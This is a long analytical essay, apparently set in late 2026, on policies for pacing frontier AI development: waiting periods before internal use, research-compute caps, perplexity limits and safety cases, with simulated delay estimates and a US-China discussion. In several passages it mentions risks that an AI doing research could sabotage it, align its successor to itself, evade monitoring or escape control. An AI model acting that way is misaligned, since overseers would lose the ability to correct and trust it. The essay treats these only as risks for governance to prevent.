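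METR did use its access to disagree with Anthropic. The company had published a risk report in August, and METR read the private version as well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible, which outsiders would not have learned without an evaluator inside the company.

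Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said in October that besides access, evaluators need the right expertise and methods consistent enough for others to compare the results. She warned that testing only a model may miss the effect of its harness, the software that lets it act as an agent. A weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one.

### What outsiders can check

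The evaluators' presence is the easiest of these measures to verify, because METR publishes its own findings and could complain if Anthropic reduced its access. Everyone can also see when a new model goes on sale, and independent researchers can try to get past its classifiers. A delay is harder to verify, because a company that never announced a release date can present any gap between releases as caution.

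Anthropic announced the training delay publicly and gave it a minimum length, but nobody outside the company can watch a pretraining run begin. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and now need its chips to tune them, which would make the pause part of the normal cycle. Jacob Young replied that Amodei had made the statement so publicly that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic used it as cover to race ahead. Young's reply is a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic might secretly start the run in December, but a weaker answer to Archimedes, because employees who saw the chips being used for tuning would have no broken promise to report.

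The public has only Anthropic's word for the 14-day wait, the internal-use limit and the staff transfers. Company records could show who used a new model during its first two weeks and why, and an evaluator with an employee's access might be able to inspect them. But the scheme is voluntary, so Anthropic would face no legal penalty for breaking a promise, and it can also change its rules. Semafor reported that it did so in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety research.

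The most useful evidence about the training delay would be a record of how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR's assessment was supposed to include a check of this. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The assessment ended too early to cover the delay, but evaluators could have compared figures from before November with those from the months that followed.

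## How waiting periods slow AI development, and by how much

A better model speeds up the research on its successor. During Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, or the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, that research continues at the older model's speed. A 60-day wait therefore delays a company by less than 60 days.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A company has just finished a new model and starts on the next one, which would take its researchers 90 days using the old model. The new model would make them 1.5 times as fast, so they would finish in 60 days if they used it immediately.

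If they have to wait 14 days before using the new model, they work at the old speed until then, which leaves 76 days' worth of work. The new model lets them do that in about 51 days, so they finish after about 65 days in total. After a 75-day wait, 15 days' worth of work remains. That takes them 10 days with the new model, so they finish after 85.

The 14-day wait has delayed the next model by about 5 days and the 75-day wait by 25, a third of the wait in each case. On each day of the wait, the researchers do work that would have taken two-thirds of a day with the new model, so they lose the other third. If a new model multiplies their speed by *s*, they lose 1 − 1/*s* days for each day they wait. That is two-thirds of a day when the new model makes them 3 times as fast, and nine-tenths when it makes them 10 times as fast.

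| Waiting period | Next model ready, if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Next model ready, if it makes research 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | about 65 days | about 39 days |
| 75 days | 85 days | 80 days |

A wait longer than 90 days would not delay this next model any further, because the researchers would finish it using the old model. The longer wait would still affect later models.

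The delays also add up over generations. Suppose each generation needs the same amount of work and again makes research 1.5 times as fast. Without waiting, the next three generations take 60, 40 and about 27 days. A 14-day wait adds almost 5 days to each, or 14 days in total. That is about 8% of the first generation's time but more than 17% of the third's, so a fixed wait has the greatest effect when progress is fastest. Amodei's comparison with a control rod depends on this.

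With a 75-day wait, the three generations take about 190 days instead of 127. The researchers finish the second generation in 60 days, before the wait on the first ends, so they build all of it with an older model. The limit of about six generations a year under a 60-day wait therefore applies only when each model helps build the next. A company can train more models than that if it builds them with older ones.

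### How much faster a new model makes research

The effect of a real waiting period depends on how much a new model adds to the one before it, which is much less than AI adds overall. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate. That figure covers all the AI in use at the company, and a waiting period would remove only the newest model's contribution.

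In one version of their forecast, they assume that the figure was 1.2 in May. If it rose steadily to 1.7 by November, the AI of 60 days earlier would have given a speed-up of about 1.5. On that rough calculation, a 60-day wait in November would have slowed research by about a tenth. The effect would be larger if AI began to improve faster.

Some of the acceleration may not come from AI. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, and labour includes work done by AI. Under this formula, a new model that doubled the labour would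 make research only about 1.46 times as fast if computing power stayed the same.

A waiting period does not reduce the extra computing power, so if Tadepalli is right, it would remove less of the acceleration than METR's estimate suggests.

### The AI Futures Model

The main estimates of the delay come from the AI Futures Model, a computer simulation. The AI Futures Project released a new version of it in December 2025. The model simulates how quickly AI takes over the software side of AI research and how much faster the research then goes. Its inputs include computing power, human labour, AI's coding skill and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

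At each step, these inputs produce progress that makes the AI better at coding and research, which adds to the inputs for the next step. Meanwhile, good ideas become harder to find. If research taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. If it does not, the acceleration can fade until the company gets more computing power. The group runs the simulation many times with different settings to get a range of possible dates.

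The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages. The first lasts until AI can do all of a company's coding, and its timing depends mainly on the trend METR measures in the length of coding tasks AI can complete. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that has research taste equal to the top human researcher's and can fully automate AI research and development. At that point, a company would rather have its AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

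The third stage, the intelligence explosion, includes Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work. Superintelligence comes later. The simulation defines it as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over a typical professional.

The group warns that only some of the settings rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It also converts skill at AI research into general ability very roughly, so any date for TED-AI is less reliable than one for SAR.

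### The estimated delays

The day after Amodei's essay, Lifland published estimates from the simulation for the legal waiting period, Anthropic's 14-day version and the postponed training run. Gould and Bostock followed a day later with estimates for superintelligence. The table also includes an estimate for a cap on research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) had proposed limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power.

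| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | SAR | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | TED-AI | about 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | SAR | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | TED-AI | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
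| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians, so half of the simulated futures have a shorter delay and half a longer one. The delay to TED-AI is longer than the delay to SAR because the effect of waiting has had more time to build up. AI also improves faster in that period, so a 60-day-old model is further behind the newest one.

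The shorter wait causes more delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days for each day of waiting, compared with 2.1 for a 60-day wait. The worked example shows the same pattern, because under a long wait researchers can finish a whole generation with an older model.

Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. They compare their 126 days with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, and conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. This criticism is fair if the wait stays at 60 days, but Amodei would let an agency lengthen it. He also wants to block models whose safeguards have fallen behind their capabilities, which the simulated wait does not include. He has said that Anthropic's 14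 days could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Häggström's estimate, which he means to be generous, is that the 14-day rule would slow AI development by 84 days in total, less than three months. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, with a 14-day wait for each, and that nobody makes any progress during the waits. Because he assumes no progress, each wait counts in full, whereas in the worked example only a third of it counts.

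The smallest figure in the table, two or three days, is for the six-week training delay, during which research continues. Lifland thinks the simulation's estimate is slightly too low. The estimate is consistent with Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial", because he was comparing it with the gaps between the leading companies. Releasing the next Claude a month late could lose Anthropic much of its lead but have little effect on when dangerous capabilities appear. The estimate leaves out whatever Anthropic gains by improving its alignment and security before the training run.

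Waiting periods can have benefits that estimates of delay don't measure. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies use a model for AI research only once perhaps nine months have passed since it finished training. They wanted to slow the intelligence explosion and to put off the point at which an AI doing the research could sabotage it, or could align the next model to itself instead of to people. Even a short wait gives testers a chance to catch a misaligned model before it starts writing its successor's training code, though it helps much less with problems that take months to appear.

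### How far to trust the estimates

Lifland makes two assumptions he calls generous about the 60- to 90-day wait. One is that the rule starts in January 2027, although Congress does not yet have a bill. Lifland and his colleagues expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, so a law that took effect at the end of that year might come too late to delay it.

The other assumption is that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. Under such a rule, a company would always be doing its research with the AI it had developed 60 days earlier. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could use smaller improvements immediately, and the delay would be shorter than the estimate.

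The simulation has a mixed record. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for the full automation of coding was the middle of 2032. Eleven months later, mainly because of METR's report, he and his colleagues all thought SAR, a later milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. Three months before the report came out, even the simulation's most aggressive settings had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress as much as the report implied. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

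Critics had already found that small changes to the settings could move the dates a long way. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes, for example, that changing the setting for how quickly the growth in AI's task lengths accelerates could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. In a later variant, from *AI Takeoff* by the LessWrong author ronbodkin (2026), AI is slow to learn one part of research taste, which is judging whether a better test score reflects something of real value. That change alone moves TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029.

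The simulation could misdate a milestone without misjudging the delay by the same amount. If AI improves more slowly than the simulation assumes, each new model adds less to research, so each waiting period causes less delay. But more generations then have to wait before TED-AI arrives, so the total delay could be shorter or longer. Lifland describes his figures as highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock's results do little to confirm them, since they come from the same simulation and would share its errors.

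The estimates are more useful for comparing the measures. A mistake about the speed of AI progress would affect every estimate to some degree, but only a very large one would make the six-week training delay matter more than a 60-day wait on every new model. The comparison with the compute cap is less certain because Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure a rough estimate.

### Loopholes

A company that wanted to avoid the wait could choose the tests on which its new model looks least impressive, or stay under the "significantly greater" threshold with a series of small upgrades. For example, if the threshold were a 10% gain on a capability index and the regulator compared each version with the one before, a company could improve its model by 3% at a time without ever having to wait.

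*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on LessWrong before Amodei's essay, proposes comparing each version with the last model to complete its waiting period, so that small gains add up. In its example, the fourth small update would bring the total gain to more than 12% and start a waiting period. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was exempt would face a penalty. Someone would still have to choose the index and the threshold.

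In the same design, the wait begins when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. The developer can then use that version only for safety testing until the set number of days has passed. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so the developer cannot swap in a stronger version halfway through. But it may keep training the model in the meantime. annawang rejected a ban on further training partly because better methods would pile up during the wait, and the company could then use them all at once.

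Work that helps both safety and capability is harder to classify. Anthropic's 14-day rule bars research "aimed at" improving capabilities. This is a test of purpose, so it would allow safety work that also happened to make the next model more capable. Amodei's proposed law would bar using the model "to enhance" future models' capabilities, which sounds more like a test of effect and could prohibit the same work.

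Dean and Larsen had to make a similar distinction for their compute cap. On the website for *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, though they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. A waiting period with such a strict test would be harder to evade, but it would also prevent researchers from using the newest model for some of the safety research that the wait is supposed to make time for. With a looser test, a company could do much of its ordinary research by calling it safety research.

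Another gap is that Anthropic's promise covers only its own use of its model. If it sold the model during the 14 days, a competitor that bought access might use it for AI research immediately. Lifland's paper with romeo, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), distinguishes rules that cover only a company's internal use from rules that also cover use outside it.

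In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that an auditor cannot verify a delay in internal use without a full account of the company's computing power. The company can run the new model on any unmonitored chips.

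## What a legal limit should act on: risk judgements or research computing power

A regulator with a full account of a company's computing power could go further than a waiting period and cap the share used to make models more capable. The AI Futures Project wants the law to set this cap. Amodei would instead let an agency stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a capability threshold before the company's safety and security have caught up. That agency would have to judge how dangerous a model is, while a regulator enforcing a cap would have to judge what each job on a company's chips is for.

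Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* on 18 November that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. This is still largely true of Amodei's thresholds, for which he has published a principle but no procedure. The cap's designers, however, published a procedure for it the day before Leicht wrote.

### Stopping a model at a threshold

Schemes like Amodei's usually rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An agency might, for example, set a threshold at the ability to do most of an AI researcher's job unaided. A company would forecast before training whether its next model would reach the threshold, and test the model during and after training. If the model reached it, the company would have to argue, for example, that the model has no tendency to sabotage its work, that monitors would catch it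 if it did, and that thieves could not take the weights. Government staff or licensed testers would check the argument. If it didn't convince them, the company would have to stop until it had fixed the weaknesses.

The company produces much of the evidence, so it could cheat by testing the model with poor tools or too little time, making it seem to fall short of the threshold. Honest testers have trouble too, because the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to test, according to METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Overestimating what a model can do delays its developer by some months, but underestimating it may lead the agency to approve a model that does irreversible harm.

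### Capping research computing power

Dean and Larsen want each company to log every job that runs on its chips, recording who started it, how long it ran, and which model and data it used. The company would convert the hours into a common unit, since newer chips do more computation per hour. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the figures, and a company over the limit would have to move chips to other work, all without anyone needing to know what any particular model can do.

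Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an imaginary company:

| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining one or two per cent also serves customers, but the company trains on the results, so it counts towards the cap. The true figures for capabilities are therefore 66% and 20%.

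A company could evade the cap by using outside computers that it leaves out of the log, or by describing capabilities research as something else. Some customers also have agreements that the company will keep no record of their conversations, so an auditor could not check what the chips serving them did. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think further checks could keep the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all the company's computing power, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21% for capabilities research. That is two-fifths more than the law allowed, but still less than a third of what the imaginary company uses without pacing.

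Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that reviewers count a job as capabilities research when they are unsure how to classify it. A law that counted everything a company does would be even harder to evade. They decided against that because they want companies to have computing power left for safety research, and because they think outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

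Accurate accounts would not show whether 15% was the right limit. And because the cap is a percentage, a company that doubled its stock of chips could double the computing power it used for research without breaking the law.

### The argument against safety cases

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's main argument against relying on safety cases. It came out on the same day as Amodei's essay and discusses a popular kind of plan rather than his wording. Lifland, who had commented on a draft, cited it the next day as the group's reason for disagreeing with Amodei. Under the plan Westover describes, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If the auditors are unconvinced, the company halts development until it has answered their objections.

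Westover starts from the premise that deploying a dangerous model is only one way an AI company can cause harm. A foreign government might also steal a new training method and use it to build a dangerous model. Even a "magic box" that could determine with certainty whether a deployment would cause direct harm would not detect the theft. This objection applies less to Amodei's plan, because it covers training as well as deployment and requires security to keep up with capability. However, an agency that checks security only when a model nears a threshold might check too late, since the method could have been stolen months earlier.

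Westover also argues that stopping late is dangerous even if everyone knows where the danger begins. A driver heading for a cliff should brake early, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Rivals and foreign governments have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, and a sudden stop might leave them too little time to reach an agreement. An agency could reduce these risks by setting its thresholds well below the point where the danger begins, but it would then have to block models that it could not show to be dangerous, and companies would object.

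The most important premise is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A company may have good reasons to think such a model is probably safe, but that is a poor standard when the possible harm is a catastrophe. The auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to give in, letting companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval", and also worries that the auditors might favour some companies over others.

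That conclusion depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a company must prove safety to a strict and independent agency, and nobody knows how to prove it, development stops. Westover also lists this outcome, as a smaller worry, because the rule might delay development so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. Westover's guess that auditors would be too lenient is plausible because so much money depends on the decision, but it is a prediction about regulators who do not exist yet.

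Finally, Westover argues that there is no time to wait for a better science of risk assessment. The break-in at Hugging Face and the poor security of AI companies already show that full speed is unsafe, and the United States has a lead of several months over China. This is a good reason to act now, but Amodei's agency could also act now if Congress created it. As a stopgap, Westover suggests several rules that don't require judging a particular model. One would forbid AI research with any model made in the last six months. Another would cap spending on research computing at 10% of companies' total at the end of 2026, or at zero. This cap would stay fixed, unlike one set as a percentage of a growing stock of chips.

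Westover wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime, and thinks governments should eventually use it to help set the pace. So Westover and Amodei disagree partly about what should come first.

### The case for thresholds

A company that obeyed a 15% cap could still build a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. The cap would delay the model but would not stop the company from deploying it. An agency applying Amodei's rule could block its deployment. The agency could also leave a harmless model unrestricted, which matters to anyone who hopes AI will soon help cure diseases.

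Dean and Larsen do not expect the year gained by their cap to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable arrangement. Under almost any such arrangement, somebody will have to decide when it is safe to continue. Amodei's agency could start practising those decisions on today's models, when its mistakes would probably do less damage. Companies would also have an incentive to improve their safeguards, which he sees as a benefit of thresholds, because better safeguards would let them move sooner.

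*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some indirect support for leaving capabilities research alone. Gan, an economist, built a mathematical model of a company that can take computing power for safety research from its customers or from its capabilities research. In the main version, moving enough computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. By contrast, Dean and Larsen's example gives customers far more computing power.

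But Gan's model sets a deadline for every capability milestone, so it rules out from the start the long slowdown that the AI Futures Project wants. The figures also depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has been able to measure.

### Whether computing power still sets the pace

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, posted on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gave some reasons to doubt limits based on computing power. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

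California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how laws can use the computing power of a training run as a sign of the model's risk. Given Kaplan's figures, such laws could miss some of the most capable models in the world.

A cap on research computing power would cover all the experiments a company runs to find better algorithms, not just the final training run. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If researchers need a lot of it to find better algorithms, a cap would slow the progress that Kaplan considers most important.

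It is uncertain how much computing power algorithmic innovations need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing power used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that capping computing power would be unlikely, on its own, to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, he also found that the requirements of the more demanding innovations were doubling every year, so a cap might have more effect now than it would have had on the innovations he studied.

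Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses research more encouraging for supporters of a cap. Nearly all of today's language models use a design called the transformer. In small experiments of about 10^15 operations, switching to the transformer from the older design it replaced was equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power. At 10^17 operations, it was equivalent to a 28-fold increase. Researchers confined to small experiments might therefore miss an algorithm's value, and a company that could not train large models could not make full use of it.

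The formula Tadepalli used to relate progress to labour and computing power gives a rough estimate of the effect. If Dean and Larsen's imaginary company cut research from 66% to 20% of its computing power and kept the same labour, it would progress at about 58% of its former speed. In practice it would slow down more, because much of the labour now comes from AI models, which also need chips.

### OpenAI's perplexity measure

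A threshold would be easier to enforce if it were a single number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies track one such number, perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). It measures how uncertain a newly pretrained model is about the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Companies usually report its logarithm, also called pretraining loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two and a half equally likely options, while a loss of 0.7 corresponds to about two options.

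Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though Pachocki says he does not know what they will be. This uncertainty supports using a general measure, since nobody can test for an ability they have not thought of, but it also makes it hard to say where the limit should be.

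OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. Reducing it from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI 11 months at the old rate but would take about seven weeks at the new one, which would give an agency little time to agree on a limit. The sample was small, though, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of the measurement.

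Kaplan replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own curve and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on a Japanese news site, lists some of Kaplan's comparisons between loss and an index of general capability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is one such index. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

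| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.9 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz had similarly noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. A limit on loss might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, as Lorica explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

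Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to a shared limit than they are. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a competent third party could solve this with a shared set of test data. They worry more about cheating. A company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

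Even so, they would welcome a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme. They doubt it would be enough by itself, because today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further tuning. Kaplan wants to combine measures of general capability, of models' ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. An agency could base thresholds on all three, but would have to decide how much weight to give each.

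### Caps, lags and combinations

The AI Futures Project is much less sure that a cap is better than a long waiting period, which it calls a deployment lag. Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, compared the two six days before Amodei's essay. They also considered a freeze, which would bar any model above a chosen level of capability from AI research. They rated caps as "similarly good or slightly better", but thought the difference was so small that campaigners should push for whichever was more feasible. If politics were no obstacle, they would have both a cap, because it slows research immediately, and a lag or freeze, for its long-term benefits. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers to block internal deployment, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessment.

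All these rules let unused progress build up, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. When a cap ends, the company can immediately move its chips back to capabilities research. When a lag ends, it already has better models, and when a perplexity limit ends, it already has better algorithms. Capabilities could then jump. Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary limit is worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. A government could reduce the jump by lifting the limit gradually.

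IFP, an American think tank, has proposed that the government set thresholds in advance for when particular kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff out of that research and into other work, such as new applications for customers. The government would not have to choose between approving a model and banning it, and companies could work at full speed until there was a reason to slow down. But the government would need good tests of what the models can do and audited accounts of how companies use their chips, and so far it has neither.

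## Whether slowing down in one country can make the risk small

Congress can impose waiting periods, research caps and capability thresholds on American companies, but not on Chinese ones. Amodei thinks the United States has a large enough advantage to slow down anyway, and would protect that advantage with chip controls. The AI Futures Project thinks the advantage allows far less time than safety requires, so it wants an agreement with China.

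### Amodei's case against stopping

Amodei rests his rejection of a pause, as infeasible and undesirable, on three premises:

1. Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.
2. AI will bring great benefits.
3. It is possible to build AI safely.

He does want to slow AI development down, to get through what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

In September, Amodei had already warned that deciding not to build AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic makes a similar case in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that democracies must lead, that they have a substantial lead in computing power, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. Amodei also believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he has a vivid sense of the harm a delay can do.

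The first premise is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason not to stop together with China. If both countries stopped and each could check on the other, neither would get there first. Amodei's conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether a verifiable agreement between them is feasible.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead in his September essay more than he demonstrated it. A slightly better model does not obviously give a country military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that people who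 think racing is in a country's own interest underestimate the risks, overestimate the benefits to the winner and neglect the alternatives. Amodei is not calling for a race at full speed, so these objections only partly apply to him. But coming first is worth less than his first premise suggests if the winner might lose control of what it builds.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible. This condition is hard to meet, because a company that thought safe superintelligence was possible but 20 years away would not have to stop.

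### The AI Futures Project's answer

Lifland thinks Amodei believes the United States can make the risk "very small" by slowing down at home. He acknowledges that Amodei doesn't quite say this, and infers it from how little the essay says about international coordination. The second essay does restate Amodei's aim of coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls, but none of his five principles for legislation depends on China's agreement.

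The AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence. It thinks this holds even if AI speeds up the safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown required, so the group concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement.

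Lifland would begin with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to get a deal along the lines of Plan A, a slowdown that both countries can verify, or Plan S, a shutdown of frontier development. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would turn to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing to China while trying to slow China down.

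### How long the lead is

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. More recent estimates are similar. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

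If China keeps up its present pace, a six-month lead gives the United States at most six extra months. It could stop for six months or work at half speed for a year, and China would have caught up by the end of either. The lead would last longer if China slowed down too. Chip controls that halved China's pace would stretch six months into a year. To gain two years, the upper end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, the controls would have to cut China's pace to a quarter of its present level, and to gain ten years, to a twentieth. With a three-month lead, each of these paces would have to be halved.

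So even Amodei's modest target requires more than the current lead, unless the controls work very well. The AI Futures Project's target seems unachievable without China's cooperation.

However, Raschka compares benchmark scores of models that the public can use, which leaves out models that American companies use only internally and any that Chinese companies keep to themselves. The gap between the best models inside the laboratories could be larger or smaller than three months.

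They also don't measure computing power. A Chinese company might match today's best American model by March and still take much longer to reach superintelligence, because it would have fewer chips to run AI researchers on. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for Plan A, America's advantage in computing power makes its lead grow. But a spy who copied the weights of the best American model would wipe out much of the lead at once.

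The figures also don't show how far either country is from superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues consider unclear. A six-month pause would be less risky for the United States if superintelligence were ten years away than if it were one year away. Countries other than China could also become rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

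### How hard alignment is

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how much time researchers need to solve alignment, but it does not reject his third premise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that researchers could probably solve alignment given enough time.

Mowshowitz objects that Amodei relies on "operational excellence". He argues that Amodei has to believe careful work will be enough, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. By staying at the frontier, the company pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner as well as to copy its safety practices. The strategy is therefore justified only if those practices make the risk acceptable. This may explain why Amodei holds the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

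Careful engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. After an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators find the cause and the next design is better. Scher and colleagues think this may not be possible with superintelligence, because the hardest alignment problems are likely to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. If they are right, success with today's models is little evidence that the same methods will work later. Amodei's approach depends on warning signs appearing early enough for a developer to notice them and hold the model back.

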